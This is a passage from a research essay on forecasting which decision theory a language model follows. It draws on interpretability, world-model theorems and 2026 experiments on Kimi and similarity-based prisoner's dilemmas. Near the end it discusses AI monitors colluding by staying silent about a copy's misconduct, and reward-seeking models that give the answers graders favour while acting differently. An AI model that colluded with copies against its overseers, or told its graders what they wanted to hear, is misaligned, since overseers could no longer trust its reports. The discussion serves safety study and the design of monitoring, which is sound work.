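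List applies a similar idea to mental states. An intention is the difference-making cause of an act if the agent would not have acted without it and would act the same way with it in similar circumstances. He thinks that physical states are often too fine-grained to be difference-making causes, since many brain states could go with the same intention to vote yes. If that also holds for networks, the cause to look for is probably something like an estimate of the other player's act, which many activation patterns could encode.

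### The interpretationist's reply

As with the bit count, an interpretationist can say that the record is only a sample of the network's dispositions. The keyword network was always disposed to cooperate with anything called a copy, so interpretationists and realists can agree that it was never evidential and that the forecaster hadn't found this out.

The interpretationist can also treat what researchers find inside the network as evidence about its untested dispositions. Similarly, an engineer who holds that a bridge's strength just is its capacity to carry weight might still X-ray the bridge to learn how much it can carry. An interpretationist who uses internal evidence this way will start from the same 40% as the realist and arrive at the same 14%.

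Somebody who judges the label only by the record so far can't give this reply. The keyword rule fits that record as well as EDT does and takes fewer bits to state, so they would prefer it by the bit count. They would then forecast that the network will cooperate, even if it is the evidential network.

The reply also makes the label harder to establish. If a network counts as evidential only if it has the right disposition towards partial copies, nobody can be sure that it is evidential while doubting how it would act towards one. The label then can't be an independent reason for the forecast. On a realist view, researchers could in principle establish the label from the network's internals and derive the forecast from it.

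An interpretationist can answer that every generalization covers untested cases. We infer that copper conducts electricity from the pieces that people have tested, and we apply the conclusion to the rest. Similarly, when a short description fits many varied choices by a network, that is some evidence that it fits the network's other choices. A realist will ask why short descriptions should extend to new cases at all. The natural answer is that a simple pattern across varied cases probably has a common cause. The interpretationist can accept this as a reason for the inference without making a common cause part of what the decision-theory label means.

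### What evidence to gather

Once both sides take all dispositions into account, they disagree in practice mostly about which evidence to collect first. Suppose the forecaster can run one more trial before the new case, with another partial copy whose match rate is 70%. The evidential network would again defect and the keyword network would cooperate. Suppose again that the reciting network would choose at random, independently each time.

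| Evidence | Forecast of cooperation at 60% |
|---|---|
| Past record only | 40% |
| Internal evidence rules out recitation | 37.5% |
| Internal evidence rules out the keyword rule | 14% |
| Network defects in the trial at 70% | 8% |
| Network cooperates in the trial at 70% | 87.5% |

If the network defects in the trial, the forecast falls further than it did with the internal evidence, because the trial is also some evidence against recitation. A trial like this takes one prompt, while identifying a mechanism could take months, so a realist who cares about forecasting should start with such trials too.

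Evidence about a network's internals becomes more valuable when no trial resembles the new case closely enough. A prompt can describe ten thousand copies of the network controlling real money, but the network may recognize the prompt as a test. The other player might also be a system that nobody has built yet. In such cases an interpretationist has as much reason as a realist to examine the internals, because nobody can observe the relevant dispositions directly.

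The two views may still encourage different mistakes, though neither mistake follows from the view itself. Interpretationists may be tempted to stop testing once a label has predicted well for a while, and realists once they have found a mechanism that looks right.

### Cases where only the truth of the label is in dispute

Realists and interpretationists can disagree even when they make the same forecasts. If a lookup machine like Block's stored EDT's answers, an interpretationist who counts only dispositions would call it evidential, while a realist would not. No further choice could show which of them is right, since they agree about every choice the machine will make.

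The same may be true of a network that follows updateless EDT and one that follows FDT, since they might never choose differently. Instrumentalists and people who think the label is literally true can also agree on every forecast. Dietrich and List describe mentalism as treating mental states like electrons or electromagnetic fields. A physicist who regards electrons as a calculating device can predict an experiment as accurately as one who believes they exist.

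Even so, facts about the mechanism may matter for forecasts about a modified network, because two networks that now make the same choices in every situation might respond differently to further training.

### Mechanisms can fail to extend too

The realist's argument for looking inside the network also has a weakness, because a mechanism that researchers find in familiar cases may not operate in new ones, and they may have misidentified it.

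*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and so found regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with a language network with random weights. A simple probe could predict to some extent, from the network's activity on 300 sentences about films, whether a sentence was positive or negative.

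Comparing a trained network with a random one helps to catch such errors, but Méloux and colleagues consider it a very weak test. They think the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same internal data and then predict different behavior on new inputs. Networks also contain redundant pathways, so removing a component that seemed important can leave the behavior unchanged because other parts take over. Other researchers call this the "hydra effect".

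Redundancy could easily mislead the forecaster in the example. Suppose one network contains both an evidential comparison and a keyword rule. With near-perfect copies, either is enough to produce cooperation, so the network still cooperates when researchers disable the keyword rule, and they might conclude that it doesn't use the rule. The two conflict when the copy is only partial, and the earlier experiments don't show which would determine the network's choice.

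The forecast of 14% assumed that the researchers had ruled out the keyword rule for certain. Suppose instead that their test reports "no keyword rule" for 90% of networks that lack one, but also for 30% of networks that have one. After such a report, the forecast is:

(0.3 × 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.18 / 0.72 = 25%

Better experiments would reduce this uncertainty. Researchers could disable the keyword rule in cases where it conflicts with EDT, and repeat the work on prompts that weren't used to find the mechanism. But to do this they would have to construct cases that resemble the new one, which an interpretationist would also recommend.

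Méloux and colleagues associate the search for one true algorithm inside a network with scientific realism. They prefer a more pragmatic standard, on which an explanation is good if it supports prediction and manipulation and still does so under intervention. By that standard, claims about a network's mechanism and interpretationist labels have to pass much the same test.

### A rule needs beliefs and values

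Even if the forecaster somehow became certain that her network follows evidential decision theory (EDT), she couldn't be certain that it would defect, because what EDT recommends depends on the network's beliefs and values.

The network may not believe the prompt. If it thinks the partial copy will match its choice with probability 0.8 rather than the stated 0.6, cooperating has an expected value of 0.6 and defecting 0.4, so it cooperates. It may have good reason to think this, such as having read that models trained on similar text tend to agree.

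The network may also care about the other player. Let w be the weight it gives to each of the other player's points, compared with a weight of 1 for its own. At a match rate of 0.6, EDT now compares:

Cooperate: 0.6 × (1 + w) + 0.4 × (−1 + 2w) = 0.2 + 1.4w

Defect: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (2 − w) = 0.8 − 0.4w

Cooperating is better if w is above 1/3, so a network that cares about the other player's points at least half as much as its own will cooperate, and it will be following EDT when it does.

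If the forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the network has beliefs or values of these kinds, her forecast of cooperation should be 20%, even though she is certain about the decision theory. That is higher than the 14% she reached earlier, when she was unsure of the decision theory but took the beliefs and values for granted. Lucas described a related problem in economics, arguing that outsiders can predict how people will respond to a policy only when they have some confidence that those people share their view of it.

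### Do capable agents have to model the world?

If forecasters knew that capable networks have accurate beliefs, they could fill part of this gap by using the true match rate in place of the network's estimate. Several recent theorems offer limited support for the assumption that capable networks have accurate beliefs.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision and knows how its environment has changed. They prove that if the agent does well enough across a wide enough range of changes, one can work out an approximate causal model of the environment from its choices. The model becomes exact as the agent's choices become optimal. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor must know roughly how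 the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

The proof relies on finding the point at which a change makes the agent act differently. Suppose that carrying an umbrella is worthwhile only if the chance of rain is above 30%, and that an experimenter can make the day dry with probability r. The chance of rain is then (1 − r) times its normal value. If an optimal agent stops carrying the umbrella when r reaches 50%, the normal chance of rain must be 60%. One can also recover the causes of rain by combining many changes to different variables.

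Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that pursue many goals in one environment. They assume that the agent can observe the environment fully and that its laws don't change. A goal can have up to n steps, and the agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an act leads from one state to another, the agent's choices determine an estimate of P with an error of at most:

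√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an event with a probability of 50%, an agent with δ = 0.1 that can handle goals of 51 steps has an error of at most about 0.11. If it can handle 201 steps, the limit is about 0.05. For an event with a probability of 1%, the limit at 51 steps is about 0.02, twice the probability itself. The guarantee is therefore weak for rare events, which unprecedented situations are likely to involve.

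An agent that pursues only immediate, one-step goals needs no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that one can't infer anything about these probabilities from the agent's choices, even if every choice is optimal. Good performance in single-round dilemmas with immediate payoffs would therefore not be enough for the theorem to apply.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends this work to agents that choose partly at random, do well only on average and can't see everything. Its central idea is to turn predictions into bets. If an event has a probability of 0.6, an agent can bet on it and win 60% of the time or bet against it and win 40% of the time. An agent that makes the wrong bet with probability w loses w/3 of its best possible success rate. If it loses at most 5%, it bets wrong at most 15% of the time, so it must be sensitive to which outcome is more likely. For an event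 with a probability of 0.51, however, it could bet wrong every time and still lose less than 5%.

These theorems give good reason to expect that capable agents are well informed about whatever their success has depended on. But few training tasks are likely to have depended on how often a network's choices match those of another company's system. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions that never affect whether it achieves its goals.

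When Richens and colleagues say that an agent "contains" a world model, they mean that the model can be recovered from the agent's policy, without examining any activations. They say explicitly that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. A giant table that implemented the same policy would also satisfy the theorem. So the result doesn't show that the network has the states realists require, which are states it uses to produce its choices, although it makes such states seem more likely in a system too small to store such a table.

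The theorem does improve in one way on the representation theorems discussed earlier. Richens and colleagues note that Savage's approach might assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts completely at random. Their theorem recovers how the environment actually works, which is possible because the agent succeeds.

### Why a world model is not yet a decision rule

A forecaster who knew everything in a network's world model would still need to know how the network uses it. Suppose the model contains three facts about another player: it cooperates half the time overall, its choice matches the network's 90% of the time, and neither player influences the other. EDT uses the match rate, which makes cooperating worth 0.8 and defecting 0.2. CDT uses the overall rate of cooperation, which makes cooperating worth 0 and defecting 1. A network using EDT and one using CDT would therefore make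 opposite choices from the same accurate model, because they put different queries to it, in the terms of MacDermott and colleagues.

The theorems can't show which query a network uses, because their assumptions exclude the cases in which the answer matters. Richens and Everitt cover only tasks in which the act doesn't affect the environment, though they expect the result to extend further. They also score each policy by intervening on the decision, so nothing in the environment depends on what kind of agent is choosing, whereas the prediction in Newcomb's problem does.

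Nayebi's result about causal knowledge assumes that choosing an act is equivalent to intervening on it, apart from a small error. But EDT and CDT recommend different acts only when observing an act and intervening on it lead to different expectations. If a network's training included few such cases, either rule would have worked about equally well, so the network's general competence doesn't show which one it follows.

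### Decisions that depend on the forecast

How much evidence a forecaster needs depends on how people will use the forecast. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) distinguishes predicting a choice, giving a plausible reason for it and explaining it, and argues that researchers should claim only as much as their evidence supports. Anyone who claims to explain a choice should specify what the explanation is about, rule out weaker accounts that would pass the same tests, and state how far the claim extends. Wang discusses language models that predict or explain *human* decisions, but the advice also applies to predicting or explaining a neural network's decisions.

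For neural networks, the corresponding claims might be:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The network chooses as EDT recommends in familiar cases | Correct predictions of new choices of the same kind | Whether a keyword rule would predict them as well |
| It does so across wordings and match rates | Trials that vary the wording and the match rate separately | Situations that no trial can reproduce |
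| An evidential comparison produces those choices | Edits to the represented match rate that change the choice as EDT predicts | Whether the comparison operates elsewhere |
| It will choose as EDT recommends in an unprecedented situation | Evidence that the comparison operates in varied new cases, and evidence about the network's beliefs and values | How far the new situation differs from all of those cases |

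One practical decision is whether to use AI systems to check one another. According to MacDermott and colleagues, several safety proposals rely on agents policing each other, in the hope that none will cover for the rest. Here, cooperating could mean staying silent about another system's misconduct, and defecting could mean reporting it. If both systems gained from silence, as in the twin dilemma, they might collude in the way that concerned Anthropic.

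If the monitor is a near-perfect copy, the developer doesn't need to know which of the three networks she has. All three have cooperated with close copies, and if they treat monitoring like the dilemma, none of them will report the copy's misconduct. That record alone is a reason to look for another monitor, or at least to test this one by planting misconduct for it to report.

If the monitor is only a partial copy, the mechanism matters more. Suppose silence would cost the developer 10 units on average, and paying people to check would cost 2. Using the AI monitor is worthwhile only if the chance of silence is below 20%. On the example's forecasts, she should pay people if she has only the past record (40%) or the unreliable internal test (25%). She could use the AI monitor if researchers had conclusively ruled out the keyword rule (14%) or the network had defected in the trial at 70% (8%).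 These figures also assume that the network believes the stated match rate and doesn't care much about the other system, so she would need evidence for both assumptions.

A different developer might want copies to cooperate, for example when thousands of them share limited computing power and can't communicate. The past record is less reassuring here than it looks, because in ordinary use the network may have no indication that the other programs are copies, and nothing would then prompt the keyword network to hold back. The developer needs trials that describe the other programs without using the word "copy" and leave the network to infer the similarity.

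Someone who lets a network handle money may need to know whether it would pay in a case like XOR blackmail. Seeing it cooperate with copies of itself doesn't answer this, because EDT and FDT both recommend cooperating but disagree about paying. Useful evidence would come from testing the network on new versions of the blackmail case, with no published verdict for it to reproduce and no sign of which answer the questioner expects.

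For some decisions, nobody will get enough evidence in time. A developer in that position can choose an arrangement that depends less on the forecast, such as having people check a random sample of everything the monitor approves. If the monitor fails to report misconduct in one case out of ten, and people check 5% of the cases it approves, they will probably find an example within a few hundred cases.

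## How well have decision-theory labels held up when training or circumstances changed?

Checking a random sample limits the harm from a bad forecast, but developers still want to know what a network will do after more training or in unfamiliar circumstances. Two studies from 2026 tested this on language models. One trained a model to defect against copies of itself and then asked it about decision theory in general. The other used models without further training and changed what the prompt said about their similarity to the other player.

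### Training a model to defect against its copies

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning in Newcomb-like situations would make a language model favor CDT more broadly. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a research note from August 2026, reports a first test on Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6.

The researchers wrote 32 versions of the twin prisoner's dilemma. In one, two stallholders at a fair choose whether to hold their price or slash it. In another, each copy writes a haiku, and mentioning a river counts as cooperating. In every prompt, the researchers told Kimi that the other player was another instance of the same model. The prompts contained no words such as "prisoner", "defect" or "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognized the dilemma.

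At each training step, Kimi answered each prompt 16 times. The researchers scored each answer by the average number of points it would win against the other 15. They then made an answer more likely if it scored above the average for all 16, and less likely otherwise.

Suppose that 12 of the 16 answers cooperate. A cooperating answer meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, while a defecting answer meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors:

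Cooperate: (11 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) / 15 ≈ 0.47

Defect: (12 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 15 = 1.6

The group's average is 0.75, so training strengthens defection. With these payoffs, a defecting answer scores about 1.13 points more than a cooperating one, no matter how many answers cooperate. But the 16 answers get 1 point each if they all cooperate and nothing if they all defect, so Kimi's average score falls as it learns to defect. Like CDT, the scoring compares the two acts while holding the other answers fixed.

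Training converged after 70 steps. At the first step, Kimi reasoned that the other stallholder would reach the same conclusion it did, and it held its price. By the last step, it still noted that the other stallholder was an instance of itself, but it cut its price because that paid more whatever the other did.

Defecting in these games is weak evidence that a model has stopped following EDT. EDT favors cooperating only if the agent and its copy have more than a 3/4 chance of acting alike. An agent that assumes they both cooperate at the same rate, and considers every possible rate equally likely, should put that chance at 2/3 and defect. In half of the prompts, a lone defector won 10 points instead of 2, which raises the threshold to 11/12.

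The effects outside the training games are more informative. When the researchers asked which decision theory is correct, Kimi named CDT 3.4 times as often as before. Other questions gave a more mixed picture:

| Question | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Is it irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma? | "yes" in 0 of 20 samples | "yes" in 18 of 20 |
| Does LessWrong recommend irrational behavior in that dilemma? | "yes" in 0 of 20 | "yes" in 0 of 20 |
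| Given that most LessWrong users one-box, do you agree more with EDT or CDT? | "CDT" in 12% | "CDT" in 25% |

### One rule or several habits?

After the training, 24 of Kimi's answers to DTBench's attitude questions moved from EDT's side to CDT's, and 2 moved the other way. Only 3 of the 24 concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies, so the training changed much more than Kimi's play in one kind of game. Another 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, 3 were stag hunts (explained below) and 3 were abstract. Kimi still answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly, so it had not simply become confused.

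After training, only about 32% of Kimi's EDT answers had changed, on net. Nearly all of them should have changed if Kimi applied a single stored rule everywhere and training had switched that rule from EDT to CDT.

The answers to the two questions about irrationality are even harder to explain with a single rule. If cooperating is irrational and LessWrong recommends it, then LessWrong recommends something irrational. After training, Kimi nearly always agreed that cooperating is irrational when asked directly, but it never agreed that LessWrong recommends something irrational. According to the Kimi note, Kimi seems to conclude in its written reasoning on the second question that LessWrong is right and cooperation is rational. Kimi also doesn't seem to have become hostile to the forum, since it called LessWrong users systematically overconfident in 58 of 100 samples after training, down from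 80.

Perhaps training strengthened Kimi's habit of checking whether an act pays more whatever the other player does. That reasoning also favors taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so it could explain many of the changed answers. The mention of LessWrong might then prompt a rival argument that Kimi had also learned. But this doesn't explain the three stag hunt answers, because cooperating in a stag hunt is better if the other player cooperates and worse if not, so neither act pays more in both cases. Those answers fit a slightly more general change, towards treating the other player's choice as fixed.

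Another possibility is that Kimi could always reason in either way, and training changed how often it starts with each. One could test this by asking several questions in a single conversation. If Kimi settles on one theory per conversation, its answers should nearly all favor the same theory. If it has separate habits for predictors, copies and abstract questions, they should agree less often. (Its first answer could influence the later ones, so the researchers would have to vary the order and check for that.)

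An interpretationist has no good single label for the trained model. "Causal" fits its play in the training games and its direct answers about cooperation, but it still gives most of its earlier EDT answers. The best short description probably must mention the prompt. For instance, Kimi might favor CDT's answer when the question presents a simple game, unless something in the prompt evokes LessWrong's arguments.

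Training changed Kimi's dispositions and may have changed its mechanism too, so a label should be tested again before it is applied to a retrained model. The earlier labels may still have been correct for the model before that training.

The experiment gives realists an unusual opportunity because the researchers trained a small set of additional weights, left the original ones unchanged, and published the additional weights. Others could look for a part of these weights that shifts Kimi's answers about copies, predictors and abstract theory together. If they found one, the changed answers would have a common cause in the narrower sense that a realist might demand. If each kind of answer depended on a different part, "several habits" would be the better description.

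### Changing the similarity instead of the model

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and a score for how similar each was to the other player. The score ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and each model made each decision ten times. At first, the prompt did not explain what the score was based on.

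The results they report fit payoffs of 2 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when only one player defects. This is the twin dilemma used earlier with a point added to every payoff, so EDT's threshold is again 75% if the score is the probability that the two acts match. But the models that treated the score as a probability most often assumed that a player who didn't match them would defect. On that assumption, with a score of b, the comparison is:

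Cooperate: b × 2 + (1 − b) × 0 = 2b

Defect: 1

An evidential agent that reasons this way should cooperate above 50%, which is also the threshold in Kundu and colleagues' formal model.

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. They responded to the score as follows:

| Model | Response as the score rises |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switch sharply from defecting to always cooperating, somewhere between 60% and 80% |
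| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Reach full cooperation in the same range, but more gradually |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Also reaches full cooperation in that range |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects at every score |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates most (70% of the time) at a score of 80%, then falls back to 0% |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both acts at every score, cooperating slightly more as it rises |

Six of the nine models therefore respond roughly as EDT predicts. FDT predicts the same if the players are similar because they share a decision procedure. GPT 5.4 mini fits CDT, and in its written reasoning it tends to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it can't control. Claude Haiku 4.5 fits none of the three theories, since an agent that cooperates because the other player is 80% similar has even more reason to cooperate at 100%.

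Kundu and colleagues also had another model classify the reasons given in the transcripts. Each player's own payoff was an important consideration throughout, while concern for the two players' joint welfare was mostly absent. At high scores, up to 96% of transcripts contained the argument that similar reasoners will choose alike. Judging by their stated reasons, the models' cooperation was not motivated by concern for the other player.

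### When the score means nothing

An evidential agent should care about where a similarity score comes from. Unlike agreement between random coin tosses, agreement on Newcomb-like problems is some evidence about whether two systems will choose alike in a dilemma.

Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the score came from one of ten sources, including personality tests, moral dilemmas, Newcomb-like problems, die rolls and coin tosses. The source made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when a high score was based on random noise. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored such scores, but when the score was 100% they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively. The score had never affected the choice of the fifth model, GPT 5.4 mini.

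This result makes "evidential" a much worse label for Gemini. Its response to the unexplained score could have come from weighing evidence or from a rule to cooperate when the prompt states a high similarity. That rule predicts Gemini's response to coin tosses, and EDT doesn't, unless Gemini misunderstood what the score measured. The label still fit when the number changed, but it stopped fitting when the number measured something else. The label fits DeepSeek and Gemma better.

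Other changes of wording had effects that are hard to derive from any decision theory. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was currently unavailable. Some models cooperated less when the prompt described the same measure in terms of differences. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation fell strangely at high scores, but rose steadily with the score once the prompt named a source. However, the models mostly adapted to new payoffs as the formal model predicts, and more reasoning brought them closer to its predictions.

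The researchers then calculated real scores for pairs of models. One method usually counted how often the two models gave the same answers to 150 questions. In the other, a model read its partner's answers and explanations and judged how similar the two models were. Nearly all the scores fell between 62% and 99%. The exceptions came from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a very hard test of expert knowledge on which the models' answers often differed.

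When the score came from the rate of agreement on that exam, players earned an average of 1.02 points, close to the payoff from universal defection. When it came from the models' own judgments about the same exam, players averaged 1.62. The models were the same in both cases, so to predict their choices, a forecaster who knew that they followed EDT would still need to know which score they would be given.

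### Forecasting from the training process

Besides a network's choices and internals, forecasters can also use its training process as evidence. They can work out which choices the training will reward, in principle even before the network exists.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied simple learning programs in situations where the reward depends on the agent's policy (the probabilities with which it chooses each act) as well as its act. One of their examples is a self-driving car. Driving carefully on a given day prevents accidents, but if other drivers know that this type of car is always careful, they may cut it off more often.

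The programs are value-based, which means they keep an estimate of the reward for each act, usually choose the act with the highest estimate, and occasionally try others. Bell and colleagues proved that if such a program settles on a policy, that policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every act it ever selects has the highest expected reward, given that the program is following it.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the agent will take one box. The expected rewards are:

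One-boxing: 10p

Two-boxing: 10p + 5

When a program one-boxes 90% of the time, one-boxing earns 9 on average and two-boxing earns 14, so the program starts to two-box more. As its probability of one-boxing falls, the average reward for each action falls too. It ends up always two-boxing and earning 5, though it would earn 10 if it always one-boxed. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy here, and defecting is the only one in the twin dilemma. In both cases the program ends up taking the action CDT recommends.

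The result assumes that the program keeps trying every act, a detail that a forecaster could easily miss. A program that always one-boxes gets no evidence that two-boxing would earn more, so it can go on one-boxing. Similarly, the Kimi note points out that a model that cooperated in every sample would give training no defections to reinforce.

What a program learns also depends on the kind of prediction. If the predictor foresees the act itself with fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomize in a way she can't predict, one-boxing is followed by higher rewards and an ordinary learning program will learn to one-box. A program that assigns values to whole policies instead of single acts will also tend towards the policy with the highest evidential value.

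Some programs never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts whether the agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo and goes there. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A program that nearly always picks the act it estimates to be best can't follow that policy, so it can't converge. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three acts in which even a program that varies its probabilities smoothly almost certainly fails to converge. In simulations of a variant of rock-paper-scissors, the act that some programs chose most often kept changing, at longer and longer intervals. If an interpretationist labeled such a program based on a long stretch of its choices, the label might soon become useless.

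Even when a program settles on two-boxing, interpretationists and realists can dispute whether to call it "causal". The program contains a number for each act but no representation of what causes what. It therefore chooses as CDT recommends, but a realist who demands representations would also require it to compute its choice in CDT's way, which it does not do.

Two commenters on the Kimi note had almost this disagreement about PPO, a common method for training language models. One thought that PPO produces evidential agents that know their own policy, so their acts aren't evidence of anything. The other thought that it produces causal agents. They agreed about which acts the training would reward, and the second suspected that the rest of their disagreement was about terminology.

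Bell and colleagues left the methods used for language models to later work. The Kimi experiment extends their result to one such method. Kimi learned to defect, as theory predicted, but theory gave no estimate of how far the change would spread. It spread to about a third of the relevant benchmark questions.

### Reward-seekers and their overseers

Alex Mallen, whom the Kimi note thanks for input, argued in 2026 that training of this kind will probably lead reward-seeking models to act on CDT. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) defines a reward-seeking model as one that actively reasons about what would lead to high reward and then acts accordingly. Reward hacking, by contrast, means getting high reward through acts the designers didn't intend, whether or not the model thinks about reward.

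Reward-seeking would help explain why what a model learns in one game might carry over to others. If a model aims for reward and has learned that it earns more by treating other copies' choices as fixed, it could apply the same method wherever it expects a score. A model that has learned only to cut prices would have no reason to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

However, the behavior of a model that uses CDT to pursue reward may not look like CDT. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) considers an agent that tries to maximize a score from an overseer, who bases the score on how much the agent's choice is worth. Both use a decision theory, the agent to pursue the score and the overseer to calculate it.

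Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor. If the overseer sees how much money the agent got and scores it accordingly, the agent's own theory determines what it does. If the overseer sees only the act and has to estimate its value, the overseer's theory does. An overseer who uses EDT will award these scores:

One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000

Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

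In Newcomb's problem, if an overseer scores choices using evidential decision theory (EDT), a causal agent will take one box, because its choice causes the score even though it doesn't affect what is in the box. If the overseer uses causal decision theory (CDT) instead, two-boxing always scores $1,000 more, so even an evidential agent will take both boxes.

| Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | Overseer sees the money | Overseer sees only the act |
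|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | EDT | one-box | one-box |
| EDT | CDT | one-box | two-box |
| CDT | EDT | two-box | one-box |
| CDT | CDT | two-box | two-box |

Real overseers may rely on both the act and the outcome, and Oesterheld covers only single decisions by agents that already have a model of the world. Still, the analysis suggests that a one-boxer might either follow EDT and want money, or follow CDT and want approval from someone who favors one-boxing. Unlike the artificial rivals discussed earlier, these two readings can be told apart with an easy test. An agent that knows its score will depend only on the money it actually receives will still take one box if it follows EDT, but will take both if it follows CDT.

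### Why haven't released models moved towards CDT?

More capable models increasingly favor the answers of EDT or FDT on DTBench, although one might expect reinforcement learning to push them towards CDT. The Kimi researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 100 times each which decision theory is correct, and both models named FDT every time.

The simplest explanation is that developers have not yet done much of the relevant training. Reinforcement learning on math or programming problems rarely makes the reward depend on what copies of the model do, so it needn't favor either theory. One of DTBench's developers favors this explanation and says they built the benchmark partly to detect a shift towards CDT if the relevant training became common.

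Developers may also train copies of a model to work together and reward them for their joint result. In the twin dilemma, the two players' total is 2 points if both cooperate, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Cooperating adds a point to the total whatever the other player does, so CDT recommends it as well. Such training would avoid the pressure to defect that Kimi was under, but it wouldn't by itself teach a model to treat its act as evidence of what its copy will do.

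A third possibility is that other parts of training outweigh the pressure towards CDT. These may include the influence of LessWrong and any direct encouragement of FDT by developers, intended or not. The Kimi experiment shows that reinforcement learning can shift such preferences, but it used games designed to make the effect as easy as possible to observe. The note concludes that the pressure may be much weaker and noisier in realistic settings.

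Finally, the models' stated views may differ from how they would act. Answering a benchmark question is an act, and graders see only the text of the answer. On Oesterheld's analysis, a causal reward-seeker that expected graders to like FDT would give FDT's answers, so Mallen could be right about such models despite the benchmark results.

There is some weak evidence against this last explanation. Training changed Kimi's choices and stated views in the same direction, so we might expect a similar change in a released model's choices to show up in its answers. Most of the models in the similarity study also cooperated when the stated similarity was high, instead of only endorsing cooperation. But the Kimi training didn't separately reward the model for expressing popular opinions, as a company's training might. And the similarity study's dilemmas were still prompts with points at stake, so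 a model disposed to give answers that win approval could have responded to them as it would to any other test.
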